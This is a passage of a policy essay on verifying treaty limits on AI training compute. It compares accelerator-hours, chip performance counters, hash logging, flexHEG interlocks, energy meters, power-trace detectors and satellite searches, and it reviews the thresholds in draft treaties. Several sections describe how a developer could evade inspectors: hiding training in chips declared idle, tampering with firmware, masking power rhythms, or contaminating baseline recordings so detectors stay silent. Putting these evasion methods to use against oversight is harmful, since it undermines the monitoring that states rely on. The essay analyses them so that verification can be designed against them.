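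In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of a company's computing that goes to improving capabilities. In their example of a company that isn't slowing down, research to improve capabilities takes 64% of the computing, serving customers takes 19%, and 7% is idle. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by a year the point at which AI starts to improve itself very rapidly.

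This kind of cap limits capabilities research to a share of a company's computing, rather than limiting the size of any one run. Under a 15% cap, a company with a million H100s could use 150,000 of them for capabilities research all year. At 40% utilisation, those chips could perform 1.9 × 10^27 operations, more than the highest training limit in the *How to Catch a GPU* comparison. A company with 1,000 H100s could perform a thousandth as many. Either company could also raise its allowance by buying more chips.

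Hours suit this purpose well because the cap concerns how a company divides its chips, which can be measured without a utilisation figure. The proposals suggest that developers could produce detailed hourly records for a treaty, though they don't support limiting a training run in hours. The procedure is new, and Larsen and Dean say that they published quickly and aren't very confident in any particular detail. They also think the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, since companies would have strong incentives to mislabel work. They believe extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

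### Idle chips

An obvious objection to accelerator-hours is that an idle hour counts the same as an hour of training, so a developer could use up its allowance while its chips wait for a repair.

Idle time is a small problem for a well-run project. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that hardware failures about every three hours during Llama's training reduced utilisation by only 1%. Much more capacity goes unused while chips are nominally busy, since a run at 40% utilisation leaves 60% of its chips' peak capacity unused. Idling is an extreme case of low utilisation, so drafters who have chosen a utilisation figure have already made some allowance for it.

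The error is also on the cautious side, because idle time can only make a run look larger than it was. A treaty could count every chip once a developer reserves it for a run, including spares that are switched on in case another chip fails. This would discourage developers from reserving more chips than they need.

Chips not assigned to a job are harder to deal with. Dean and Larsen give idle computing its own category, which covers spares, downtime and new racks that haven't entered service. That is better than leaving those hours out of the accounts, but even a normal amount of idling could hide a great deal of training. If a company with a million H100s reported that 7% of its capacity was idle, that would be 613 million accelerator-hours a year, enough for about 870 training runs of 10^24 operations each at 40% utilisation. The company's own log can't prove that those chips were idle,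 so inspectors would need a reading from the chips themselves or from their power supply.

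## The case for counters inside the chips

A chip counter is a small circuit that tallies events as the chip works, such as the clock cycles in which its arithmetic units are busy. It could show whether a supposedly idle chip had been idle. The case for using counters in a treaty is that they record work the chip has done, so an inspector with trustworthy readings from every chip would not have to rely on the declarant's account of the model or assume a utilisation rate.

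Counters already work well for companies that monitor their own chips, but nobody has yet built one that a distrustful foreign government could rely on.

### What present chips record

According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the H100 has counters for operations, instructions, memory accesses, traffic to other chips and power. Some of these change between chip generations. *Hardware-Attributed Operator Profiling for PyTorch* (2026) describes a tool that reads 20 counters on NVIDIA chips, but one of them is missing from the newer Blackwell chip used in the paper's experiments. If a treaty named a particular counter, later chips might not have it.

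*Pagoda* (2025), a study of neural networks on small devices, describes a common method for converting counter readings into operations. It counts each addition or multiplication as one operation, each combined multiply-and-add as two, and each instruction that multiplies whole blocks of numbers as 2,048. The last figure is specific to one generation of NVIDIA chips.

Such detailed profiling slows the job down, so it suits short tests better than months of monitoring. A cheaper method comes from Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, who work at NVIDIA. They use only two readings. One is the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices, are active. The other is the chip's clock speed, which changes constantly with heat and power:

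utilisation = share of cycles active × actual clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed

For example, an H100's tensor cores can run at up to 1.83 billion cycles per second. If they are active in half of all cycles and the clock averages 1.35 billion cycles per second, utilisation is 37%. The chip then performs about 365 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers.

The method doesn't count arithmetic done outside the tensor cores. This barely changes the total for an honest developer, because matrix multiplication makes up 99.8% of the operations in a typical layer of a language model. A developer could evade the counter by moving arithmetic to the chip's other units, but on an H100 those units perform only a sixteenth as many operations per cycle as the tensor cores.

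These two readings leave out several things that an inspector would want to know:

- **The number format.** An active cycle counts the same with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, although the chip performs twice as many operations. The inspector has to learn the format some other way.
- **The purpose of the work.** Tensor cores are also busy when a company serves customers, so a high reading doesn't prove that anyone was training a model.
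- **Which job did the work.** Erben and colleagues note that utilisation can't be measured separately for several processes sharing one GPU. If a chip trains one model with 16-bit numbers while running another with 8-bit numbers, the regulator sees one combined figure. They would apply the peak rate of the smallest format in use, which in this case would count the 16-bit work at twice its true size. They expect such sharing to be rare in frontier training.

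### How accurate the readings are

Pedersen and colleagues tested their method on matrix multiplications, where the sizes of the matrices determine the exact number of operations. They ran 500 multiplications for each of seven combinations of chip and number format. The utilisation measured by the counters was usually one to three percentage points too high.

Most of that error comes from padding. Chips process matrices in tiles of fixed size. When a matrix doesn't fill the last tile, the software fills the gap with zeros, and the chip multiplies those too. The extra work averages 2–3% for large matrices with convenient dimensions, but it can exceed 50% for small ones. After correcting for padding, Pedersen and colleagues got within two percentage points of the true utilisation in at least 95% of tests for every combination. For a run at 40% utilisation, an error of two points makes the total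 operation count wrong by 5%.

The correction for padding depends on the sizes of the matrices, which are part of the model's architecture. An inspector who isn't allowed to see the architecture would have to use the uncorrected reading. But padding makes a run look larger than it was, so it doesn't help a developer who wants to understate its compute.

Results from real training jobs were less consistent. Across 608 jobs on H100s, average utilisation was 25.0% according to the counters and 25.1% according to the training software, which calculates operations from the model. These averages were close because the errors in individual jobs cancelled out. For a typical job, the two figures differed by 6.2 percentage points, about a quarter of the average. The gap was smaller for large jobs, averaging between 2% and 12% of the calculated figure for groups of jobs using 768 chips or more.

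Some of the disagreement came from errors in the software. In one job, which trained a mixture-of-experts model on 288 chips, the software reported 54% utilisation when the counters showed 26%. The software assumed the experts' inputs were wider than they were, which inflated its count of operations about threefold. This is good evidence for counters, since a regulator relying on the software's calculation would have accepted a badly wrong number from a developer who wasn't trying to cheat.

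Pedersen and colleagues conclude that large disagreements consistently came from errors in the software. But in their own example, the counters still read almost 40% higher than the corrected figure of 18%. The paper doesn't explain the remaining gap, which may be due to padding. Nobody in these tests was trying to fool the counters.

### Operations the calculation leaves out

Even a perfect counter would often show more operations than 6ND, mainly because many developers save memory by recomputing results of the forward pass when the backward pass needs them.

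If the chips repeat the whole forward pass, they perform another 2N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters. This raises the total by a third, from 6N to 8N. Pedersen and colleagues found a gap of nearly this size in a model that generates video, with utilisation at 26% according to the software and 34% according to the counters. Including the repeated forward pass raised the calculated figure to 33%. Developers can also recompute only some of the results, which adds fewer operations. Repeated steps after a hardware failure widen the gap further, because the counters include both attempts.

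Limiting all executed operations, including repeated ones, would be simpler than following the EU and letting developers subtract recomputed operations. Inspectors could apply the limit without knowing how a developer managed its memory. Under the EU's approach, a developer could train without recomputation, claim to have used it throughout, and subtract a quarter of the counter reading. A run of 1.33 × 10^24 operations would then appear to comply with a limit of 10^24. Counting repeated operations would be somewhat unfair to developers whose chips have little memory, since they rely on recomputation most.

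### Shavit's logging proposal

The idea of having AI chips keep records for treaty inspectors goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). At random moments, a chip's firmware (its built-in low-level software) would copy the part of the model held in the chip's memory and store a hash of the copy, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes at all. If the timing were predictable, a developer could swap in a permitted model just before each copy. The chips in this proposal would not count operations.

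The developer would keep a full record of each training run, including its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would collect hashes from a random sample of chips and ask the developer to show which run had produced each one. They would check the answer partly by re-running parts of the training. An accurate record would show the run's total operations, among much else.

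Sampling keeps the number of inspections manageable. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and each saves a copy about once every ten days. Inspectors would need to examine 771 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 operations within a month of its end. By the same formula, MIRI's limit of 10^24 would require examining about 7,600 chips a year. These figures apply only to runs that reach twice the limit, because a copy saved before a run crosses the limit can't show a violation.

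Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could look for runs of 10^25 operations among 10 million chips worldwide. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

### Adding up the operations of a whole cluster

A reading from one chip doesn't show which model the work went into, so a developer could present one large run as several small ones. Shavit's method avoids this problem. For counters, Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose tracing operations from chip to chip. Their system, flexHEG, adds a small "guarantee processor" to each accelerator and seals both inside an enclosure that shows or responds to tampering. In the version they use for counting, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through a component called the interlock.

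The count works as follows:

1. The operator switches every accelerator off and on again to erase anything left in memory.
2. Each interlock creates a new session number for its accelerator and sets the count to zero.
3. When an accelerator sends data to another, its interlock attaches a log. The log lists every accelerator whose work could have influenced the data, with the number of operations each had performed.
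4. The receiving interlock adds any new accelerators to its own log. If an accelerator appears in both logs, it keeps the higher number.
5. When the trained model leaves the cluster, it carries a signed certificate containing the log. The sum of the entries is the model's total.

Logging each accelerator's operations separately prevents double counting. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each kept only a running total, B would report 3,000 and A would add that to its own 2,000, making 5,000. With separate entries, A's log lists 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000.

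A developer might try to bring in the results of an earlier run disguised as training data. The interlock therefore hashes data from outside and logs the hash and the amount, so that an auditor can later confirm having inspected data with that hash. Alternatively, the rules could require data to have existed for some time before a developer uses it. Petrie and Aarne calculate that with a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month delay, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 by chaining runs. Developers could freely bring in small amounts of unexplained data, as long as the log recorded the total.

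A log covering a million sources would take up roughly 30 megabytes, which is small next to the gigabytes that accelerators routinely send each other. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), an overview of the same system, compares the logs to receipts that inspectors could trace back to the random numbers that training started from.

The total is usually an overestimate because it includes all work that could have influenced the model, whether or not it did. But Petrie and Aarne note that it can leave out work that an accelerator never passes on, such as failed attempts to generate training examples.

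The bigger weakness is that the scheme needs each interlock to already have a count of the operations its own accelerator has performed. The protocol protects only the addition of these counts. Petrie and Aarne suggest getting the counts from performance counters, the code the chip runs, or its power use.

### What engineers have built

Progress since 2023 has mostly been in monitoring chips whose operators cooperate. NVIDIA has deployed the method from Pedersen and colleagues across large fleets of chips, where it exposed a debugging setting that was slowing one job by a factor of 2.5. The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab have been working on signed records of the software and data used in training.

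Secure counting is much less advanced. In April 2026 Ansari wrote that on-chip metering still needed research and development, and cited an assessment that found no working prototypes. Ansari rates the existing counters as the cheapest starting point but the weakest against a determined adversary, because engineers designed them for debugging and operators can reach them through the firmware.

The operator also controls who sees the readings. Access to the counters requires permission from an administrator of the host machine, according to NVIDIA's support page *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM*. Under a treaty, that administrator would work for the party making the declaration.

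The H100 has a more secure mode, called confidential computing, which protects data from the machine's owner and can provide evidence of which software is running. But NVIDIA disables all the performance counters when this mode is fully on, because attackers could use them to infer secrets about the computation. An inspectorate would need new firmware that released only coarse totals, such as one figure per day.

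### Who has to trust the counter

Most advanced AI chips come from American companies, so China would have to rely on firmware written and signed by an American company. It might reasonably fear that the firmware sent secrets abroad or contained a hidden off-switch. Other countries would worry that the chipmaker could sign a special version that undercounted for American developers. Shavit raises the possibility of this kind of collusion and leaves it as an open problem.

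Petrie and Aarne's main reply is to make the guarantee processor separate from the accelerator and publish its design. Each country could then choose chips at random, scan them, and compare the scans with the published design. A device could also contain several guarantee processors from different manufacturers and check that they agree. Updates would need signatures from several governments, so no single government could change the rules.

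That helps with the guarantee processor, but the accelerator would remain a proprietary chip. Petrie and Aarne would treat it as a black box and have the guarantee processor repeat a random sample of its calculations. They suggest a processor with about 1/192 of the power of a Blackwell chip. Repeating calculations this way seems the best answer to distrust of the chipmaker, but it needs reliable access to the accelerator's data, and nobody has shown it working on a large training run.

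A counter that only reports should also be easier for states to accept than one that can stop the chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes chips that halt automatically when a run reaches its limit. This would prevent violations instead of just detecting them, but whoever controlled the limit would have power over another country's computers. Ansari expects many states to reject such remote control.

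The declarant has the chips in its own building, so it could try to tamper with them. Many chips run only firmware signed by the manufacturer, but an attacker can sometimes defeat the check by disturbing the chip's voltage at the right moment. Petrie and Aarne accept that governments can probably break into the best current enclosures. They argue that inspectors don't need an unbreakable chip if tampering leaves marks, because a cheat would have to tamper with many chips without being caught on any of them. Shavit and Ansari make similar arguments.

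This argument is weaker for lower limits. A run of 10^25 operations in 90 days takes about 3,250 H100s at 40% utilisation, and if the developer tampered with all of them, a random inspection would have a fair chance of finding one. A run of 10^24 takes only 325 chips, or 80 if it lasts a year, and an intelligence agency could realistically tamper with 80.

### Chips without the feature

Secure counters would also arrive late. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chipmakers would need one to four years to add them to their designs, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier training for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If the work began in January 2027, chips with secure counters would replace the older ones in frontier training between late 2030 and late 2034, years after MIRI imagines its treaty taking effect.

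Proponents hope to shorten the wait by retrofitting existing chips. Petrie and Aarne favour replacing the network card, which already handles traffic between servers and could be redesigned by third parties. They think deployment could take two to four years if integration goes smoothly. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years. Meeting either schedule would require help from chipmakers or data-centre operators. Retrofitted parts are also easier to detach than circuits inside the chip.

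Chips that inspectors can't find won't be retrofitted, and Shavit points out that such chips limit how small a training run a treaty can reliably detect. For known chips without secure counters, inspectors could count accelerator-hours instead and assume high utilisation, which would give owners a reason to accept the retrofit. Inspectors could also measure electricity use from outside the chip, as an early flexHEG prototype already does. Petrie and Aarne consider power readings difficult to falsify without physically modifying the equipment.

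## The case for metering energy

An inspectorate can measure electricity with its own equipment by sealing a meter onto a power cable outside the chips, so the reading never passes through hardware or software that the declarant controls. Every operation uses some energy, so the reading also sets an upper bound on the work the chips can have done. Nobody could reconstruct a model's design or training data from a monthly total of kilowatt-hours.

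Ansari points out that data centres already meter each facility's total power, and considers this good enough today for coarse monitoring.

A meter works best when it only has to confirm that chips are off. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues would require owners to switch off chips whose use inspectors can't verify, with continuous checks that they stay off. Meters can also help confirm that chips have stayed on. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists electricity meters among the ways to check that a chip has run without interruption, which matters if an owner could use a restart to remove the monitoring firmware.

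### Where the meter sits

A site has only a few incoming power cables, so meters on them are cheap and easy to guard. But the further a meter is from the chips, the more unrelated equipment its reading includes.

| Location | What the reading includes | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | The accelerator and its memory, including idle draw | Every chip needs a sensor |
| Rack | Also the host processors, network cards, fans and power-supply losses | Several jobs may share the rack |
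| Hall | Also network switches, storage and other tenants' machines | Inspectors must separate one tenant's use from another's |
| Site | Also chillers, pumps, transformers and offices | Cooling varies with the weather, and on-site generators may bypass the meter |

Chips also draw power when idle, which complicates all of these readings. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that an idle A100 drew between 63 and 96 watts, depending partly on what it had just been doing. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), they report that a busy A100 draws about 370 watts. A busy hour therefore uses as much electricity as four to six idle hours.

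The company in the earlier example has a million chips and reports 7% of them idle. If its chips behaved like A100s, secretly putting the idle ones to work would add about 20 megawatts (MW) to a total of roughly 350 MW. The company could hide the increase from a site meter by running its other chips about 6% less hard, but meters on the supposedly idle racks would show it immediately.

### From kilowatt-hours to operations

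*How to Catch a GPU* puts the power draw of 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 MW, or one kilowatt-hour per H100-hour. At that rate, a site full of H100s that used one gigawatt-hour in a month would have run for about a million accelerator-hours, or 1.4 × 10^24 operations at 40% utilisation.

That estimate depends on assumptions about overheads, chip power and utilisation, and the table gives a range for each. The first two ranges are illustrative, while the range for utilisation is the usual one for language models.

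| Step | Assumption | Result | Highest ÷ lowest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity reaching the chips | 60% to 80% of the site's total | 600 to 800 megawatt-hours | 1.3 |
| Accelerator-hours | Each chip draws 500 to 700 watts on average | 860,000 to 1.6 million | 1.4 |
| Operations, with 16-bit numbers | 20% to 60% utilisation | 6 × 10^23 to 3.4 × 10^24 | 3 |

The highest total is more than five times the lowest, and MIRI's limit of 10^24 lies between them. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because a chip with low utilisation tends to draw less power, so the extremes are unlikely to coincide. But a developer using 8-bit numbers could double the highest total.

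Most of the uncertainty comes from utilisation, which affects accelerator-hours just as much. Inspectors who have a reliable count of the hours therefore gain little by estimating them from electricity. Such an estimate is more useful when inspectors doubt the declared hours or can't enter the building.

Energy can also be converted directly to operations by dividing it by the energy each operation uses. To measure the energy per operation, Kimpson, Baker and Graham ran matrix multiplications on an A100 in 60 configurations, varying the number format, where the chip kept the data, and the values it multiplied. The results ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules per operation (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule). Most of this 25-fold range came from the number format, but the values also mattered, because transistors use energy when they switch and multiplying zeros switches fewer of them.

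With 16-bit numbers alone, the energy per operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. One kilowatt-hour at the chip is therefore enough for between 1.6 × 10^18 and 3.3 × 10^18 operations. This twofold range matters because the developer chooses the values and can take advantage of it.

### How much work a meter can miss

A developer could declare some legitimate work, carry it out as cheaply as possible, and spend the energy it saved on secret training. Inspectors would have to accept the total reading, because the legitimate work might have used that much energy by itself. Kimpson and colleagues calculate the most work that a developer could hide this way:

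hidden operations = (declared operations × spread in their energy cost + uncertainty in idle energy) ÷ lowest energy cost of a hidden operation

The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. As the declared work increases, it uses more energy that could conceal hidden work, but it leaves less time to do that work. In the worst case, the declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity, and the developer could hide 1.16 times as many operations as the chip could perform at its 16-bit peak rate over the whole period. The figure exceeds one because the hidden work could use 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast. If the hidden work had to use 16-bit numbers, the figure would be 0.66.

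This is an upper bound, and perhaps no real schedule can reach it. But Kimpson and colleagues also built a working attack. They ran the same declared work twice, first with values that take more energy to process, then with values that take less, and added hidden 8-bit work to the second run so that the total energy matched. The attack hid up to 41% of the chip's capacity.

Inspectors can do much better if they know more about the chips and the hidden work. In the calculations, the bound falls as they add three conditions:

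- If inspectors re-run the declared work on their own chips and measure its energy cost, the bound falls to 0.34.
- If the hidden work also has to resemble a real language model, whose operations cost about five times as much as multiplying zeros, the bound falls to 0.071.
- If inspectors can also rule out the low idle draw of a chip that has only just been switched on, the bound falls to 0.059.

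Re-running the work helps only if inspectors know the clock speed at which the developer's chips ran, and they don't yet have a deployable way to determine it. Without the clock speed, the bound stays close to 1. Even a bound of 0.059 is large under a strict treaty. If it held for H100s, a site with 1,000 of them could hide 1.8 × 10^24 operations a year, nearly twice MIRI's limit.

Chips that are supposed to be idle are easier to check because they have no declared work to account for their energy use. By the same formula, the owner could secretly use at most 26% of an idle chip's capacity, or 5% if the hidden work has to resemble a real language model. For the company with a million H100s, 5% of the idle chips' capacity is about 1.1 × 10^26 operations a year, enough for about 110 runs at MIRI's limit, compared with about 870 without metering.

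All these figures come from one model of GPU, and Kimpson and colleagues read the energy from the chip's own counter. An external meter would also measure the energy used for cooling and lost in power conversion, which would make it easier to hide work.

### Recognising training from its power trace

A chip's power draw rises and falls many times a second, and training produces a recognisable pattern. After each forward and backward pass, the chip updates the model's parameters. Memory speed limits this step, so the arithmetic units do less work and the power draw briefly dips.

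In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200, an NVIDIA chip newer than the H100. They recorded 930 five-second traces covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. After learning from some of the models, their software sorted traces from the others into training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy.

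The researchers also disguised training in four ways, each of which slowed it by 28% to 69%. The software detected at least 99% of the traces for three of these disguises, even when that kind of disguise was new to it. The hardest to detect was a run that trained only a small add-on to the model, a method called LoRA, and mixed the updates with long stretches of inference. The software detected 48% to 88% of those traces, and at least 98% once the researchers added a rule to look for the dip in power.

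These results may apply to only one chip, but Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) offers some reassurance. They reached 98.2% accuracy across nine GPU models, using nine readings, including power, that the chips report about themselves once a second. But a developer could falsify those readings, so their method, unlike an external probe, depends on tamper-resistant chips.

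*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes software that learns only the current pattern of declared work and raises an alarm at anything else, so it needs no examples of cheating. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200 running a small model. The software detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If that rate is typical, a site with 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would need a way to combine evidence from many chips.

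The bigger danger is that the developer tampers with the examples of declared work. Kimpson found that adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm level was enough to stop the software from detecting one kind of hidden training. The software still raised no alarm on declared work, so inspectors would have had no sign of the tampering.

#### Power traces from a whole data centre

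Putting a probe on every chip would be a large undertaking, but a meter on the whole building might work instead. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then slow down together to exchange results, often about once a second. In their data-centre paper, Kimpson and colleagues simulated this rhythm and wrote software to follow it as its speed changes. The software detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of recordings of permitted work. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, so a monthly electricity bill would not work.

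The best way to disguise training was to vary the amount of work between parameter updates. The strongest form of this hid training in 73% of five-minute recordings, but the software still caught 87% of such runs within a day. Varying the work also made learning less efficient, and in a small experiment the disguised run needed 93% more compute to reach the same result.

These numbers are encouraging, but the power data came entirely from a simulation. The software also searched for rhythms between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, and the Llama run, at about six seconds per step, falls below that range. Inspectors could extend the search to slower rhythms by using longer recordings. A large battery could remove the rhythm altogether by charging whenever the chips slowed down. Inspectors would then have to move their meter to the cable between the battery and the chips.

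Detecting training doesn't reveal how large the run is. MIRI's treaty would permit small runs, and a legal run would trigger the same alarm as an illegal one. The probe on the H200 couldn't have measured the run's size, because it responds only to changes in current.

High-frequency energy readings also weaken the claim that metering protects secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which attackers recovered the architecture and even the parameters of neural networks from physical signals. A state might accept a meter that records daily totals but object to one that takes millions of readings a second.

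### Finding undeclared sites

Electricity and heat can also help inspectors find undeclared data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that satellites can reliably detect sites above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. In one test, software that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones.

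Smaller sites are much harder to spot, but they can still do a lot of training. The last column of the table assumes 40% utilisation.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Time to perform 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 10 months |

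Satellite detection therefore works much better for a high limit than for a low one. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need about ten months to reach 10^26 operations, which would give inspectors time to find it. Under MIRI's lower limit, the hardware for an illegal training run could fit in a shipping container.

Steady power use in utility records isn't enough to identify a data centre, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw power steadily day and night. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, so inspectors could plausibly investigate each one. But a site drawing 0.1 MW is hard to distinguish from millions of ordinary commercial customers. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of only 0.15 MW.

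The 10 MW figure comes from a single analysis and assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But an owner could generate its own power to stay out of the utility's records, and *How to Catch a GPU* doesn't rule out hidden sites with as many as 100,000 H100-equivalents. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres.

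### Why nobody writes the limit in kilowatt-hours

The EU's AI Act already requires the technical documentation for general-purpose models to include their "known or estimated energy consumption". Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator could use this figure to infer how many hours the hardware ran, convert the hours into operations, and compare the result with the developer's own totals. They warn that the energy data would have to be detailed enough, and that a developer could still falsify all its figures so that they agree.

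A further problem is that Meta's energy figure for its Llama run is an estimate. Meta calculated it by multiplying accelerator-hours by 700 watts, so a regulator who divided it by 700 watts would get Meta's hours back. Comparing energy with hours is useful only if the energy figure comes from a meter.

That suggestion uses energy only as a cross-check, and the treaty proposals don't use it as the legal unit either. None of the thresholds listed in *How to Catch a GPU* is in units of energy. Erben and colleagues consider training costs and test scores as alternatives to operations, but not electricity.

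A limit in kilowatt-hours would have most of the drawbacks of a limit in accelerator-hours and some new ones. At one kilowatt-hour per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, MIRI's limit comes to about 700 megawatt-hours. A developer could fit a larger run into that allowance by buying more efficient chips, switching to 8-bit numbers or moving to a colder climate where cooling takes less power. Drafters could exclude cooling to be fair to hot countries, but inspectors would then need meters closer to the chips, which is less convenient than metering the whole site.

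A cap on a site's power supply, in megawatts, would be simpler to enforce than a cap on energy use, but it would limit only the speed of training, not the total size of a training run. A 1 MW site that can perform 10^24 operations in a month can perform 10^25 in ten months.

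## The case for a limit in one unit and checks in others

A cap on speed is more useful alongside a cap on total operations, because the two together determine how long an illegal training run would take. Most draft agreements contain both in some form. They ban training runs above a certain number of operations and limit, in FLOP/s or H100-equivalents, how much computing power anyone may keep without close supervision. Inspectors would use chip counts, counters and electricity meters to check that owners obey.

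The two rules deal with different kinds of cheating. Under the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues, a developer planning a run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations has to give inspectors access to all its training code and data and an estimate of the total operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. With this access, the inspectors can calculate the operations themselves. But a developer with a secret run won't submit records, so inspectors can only look for its hardware. The cluster rule matters here because any hardware that inspectors miss should be too slow to finish a banned run in a reasonable time.

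### Thresholds in the drafts

*How to Catch a GPU* lists the thresholds in four drafts, and two of its entries need correcting against the drafts themselves.

In the *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, proposes a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s. The survey lists this simply as a limit on processing speed, but it applies to running a finished model, not to the cluster that trains one. The survey also attributes a ban at 10^25 operations to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. In its discussion of thresholds, that paper mentions 10^25 only as a figure that proposals often use to trigger closer scrutiny.

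The table gives the corrected figures. Those for *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Miotti and colleagues, are the survey's.

| Draft | Training banned above | Training supervised above | Rule on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 operations, or 10^23 for further training of older models | 10^22 operations | More than 16 H100-equivalents only in declared, monitored facilities |
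| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 operations | 10^25 operations (licence) | Licence above 10^17 FLOP/s, ban above 10^19 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 operations | 10^25 operations (registration) | Extra verification for clusters above 10^18 FLOP/s; ban on running models above 10^20 |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | No figure of its own; cites 10^25 operations as a common trigger for scrutiny | – | No figure of its own; cites 10^20 FLOP/s |

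The drafters agree far more on the unit than on the number. *Taking control* (2023), an earlier paper by Miotti and Wasil, recommended starting at 10^24 operations, and Miotti's figure has since risen a thousandfold. Some drafts also set more than one limit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal by Bilge that would reserve training above 10^23 operations for a joint international laboratory and forbid the laboratory to exceed 2.5 × 10^25.

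Dividing a limit on operations by a limit on speed gives the time a cluster running at that speed would need to reach the limit on operations. At full speed, the largest cluster allowed without special supervision would reach the ban in 2 years under the Scher draft, 32 years under Aguirre's and 317 years under Miotti's. The Scher draft has by far the strictest cluster rule, but its ban is so low that it still leaves the smallest margin. The two figures in *Toward a Global Regime* would work poorly together, because a cluster running at 10^20 FLOP/s performs 10^25 operations in 28 hours.

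The two rules should also apply independently of each other. According to *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an analysis by the law firm Fenwick, the revoked US executive order applied its threshold of 10^26 operations only to training in a single data centre capable of 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 101,000 H100s. A developer could have avoided the reporting duty by spreading the run over several smaller data centres.

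### Sixteen chips for two years

Sixteen H100s have a combined 16-bit peak rate of 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second. At that rate, they would take 730 days to reach 10^24 operations, which is the figure MIRI gives. MIRI thinks a run this long would be unprecedented and somebody might detect it.

The real time depends on utilisation and on the number format.

| Utilisation | Time to 10^24 operations, 16-bit numbers | Time to 10^24 operations, 8-bit numbers |
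|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 years | 1.0 year |
| 60% | 3.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 50% | 4.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 40% | 5.0 years | 2.5 years |
| 20% | 10.0 years | 5.0 years |

Scher and colleagues also get two years, but they assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. Using 8-bit numbers doubles the peak rate, and halving the utilisation cancels that gain. Two years is therefore a fair estimate for a skilled developer using 8-bit numbers and a very cautious one for a developer using 16-bit numbers.

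The same 16 chips would pass the lower threshold of 10^22 operations in about a week. The drafters accept this because they think training on so few chips probably poses little risk. They also wanted a rule that ordinary people wouldn't break by accident, and 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

A developer could try to get around the rule by combining several small clusters. The draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between the machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work on a job together. Ten groups of 16 chips training one model over the internet would therefore break the rule. They would also reach 10^24 operations in six months, at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers. But inspectors would have to find them, and MIRI concedes that clusters of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably. *Toward a Global Regime for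 Compute Governance* cites work at Google DeepMind in which distributed training needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between machines, with similar results, so slow connections will probably do less each year to prevent this kind of evasion.

### The clauses such a treaty needs

If a treaty states its limit in operations and inspectors measure something else, the treaty has to explain how to convert their measurements into operations. Articles II to IV of the Scher draft contain some of the necessary clauses. Negotiators would have to fill the gaps, but they are no reason to reject the draft, since it leaves many details to annexes.

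#### A conversion table

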